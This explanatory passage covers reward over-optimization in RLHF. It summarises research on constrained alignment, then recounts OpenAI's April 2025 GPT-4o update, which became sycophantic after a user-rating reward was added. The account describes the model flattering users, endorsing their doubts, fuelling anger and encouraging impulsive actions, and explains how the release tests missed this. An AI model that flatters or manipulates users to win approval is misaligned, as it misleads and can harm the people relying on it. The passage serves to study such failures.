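*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the idea to a single reward from a language model, using the most cautious stopping point from several trial runs as the limit. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledged that standard methods guarantee good behaviour only for the average of the policies seen in training, not for the final one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this theoretical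 gap. It sets a minimum for each constrained objective, which keeps training from neglecting that objective but does not stop training from pushing its reward too far. Li and colleagues also report that constrained training lost much of its accuracy in their experiments, so learned multipliers do not fully solve the problem of an easy reward either.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind in a widely used product came from adding a reward that seemed useful by itself. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These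 ratings are often informative, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Adding a second signal can change which answer ranks first even when the primary signal stays the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, so the honest answer ranks first. User ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. The totals are 1.4 and 1.6, so the flattering answer now ranks first because its 0.5-point lead in user ratings outweighs its 0.3-point deficit in the primary reward.

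OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and OpenAI reports no test that removed only the thumbs signal. It doesn't say what the primary reward signal consisted of, so the episode is evidence about adding reward signals in general, not about combining a written rule with a learned model.

The tests before release missed the problem. OpenAI tests many small changes separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial. The combined model also did well on the standard evaluations, but none of the tests used to decide on its release tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI's measures for such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial probably shared the bias of the reward it was supposed to check.

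Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers. By Sunday 27 April, it had concluded the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.
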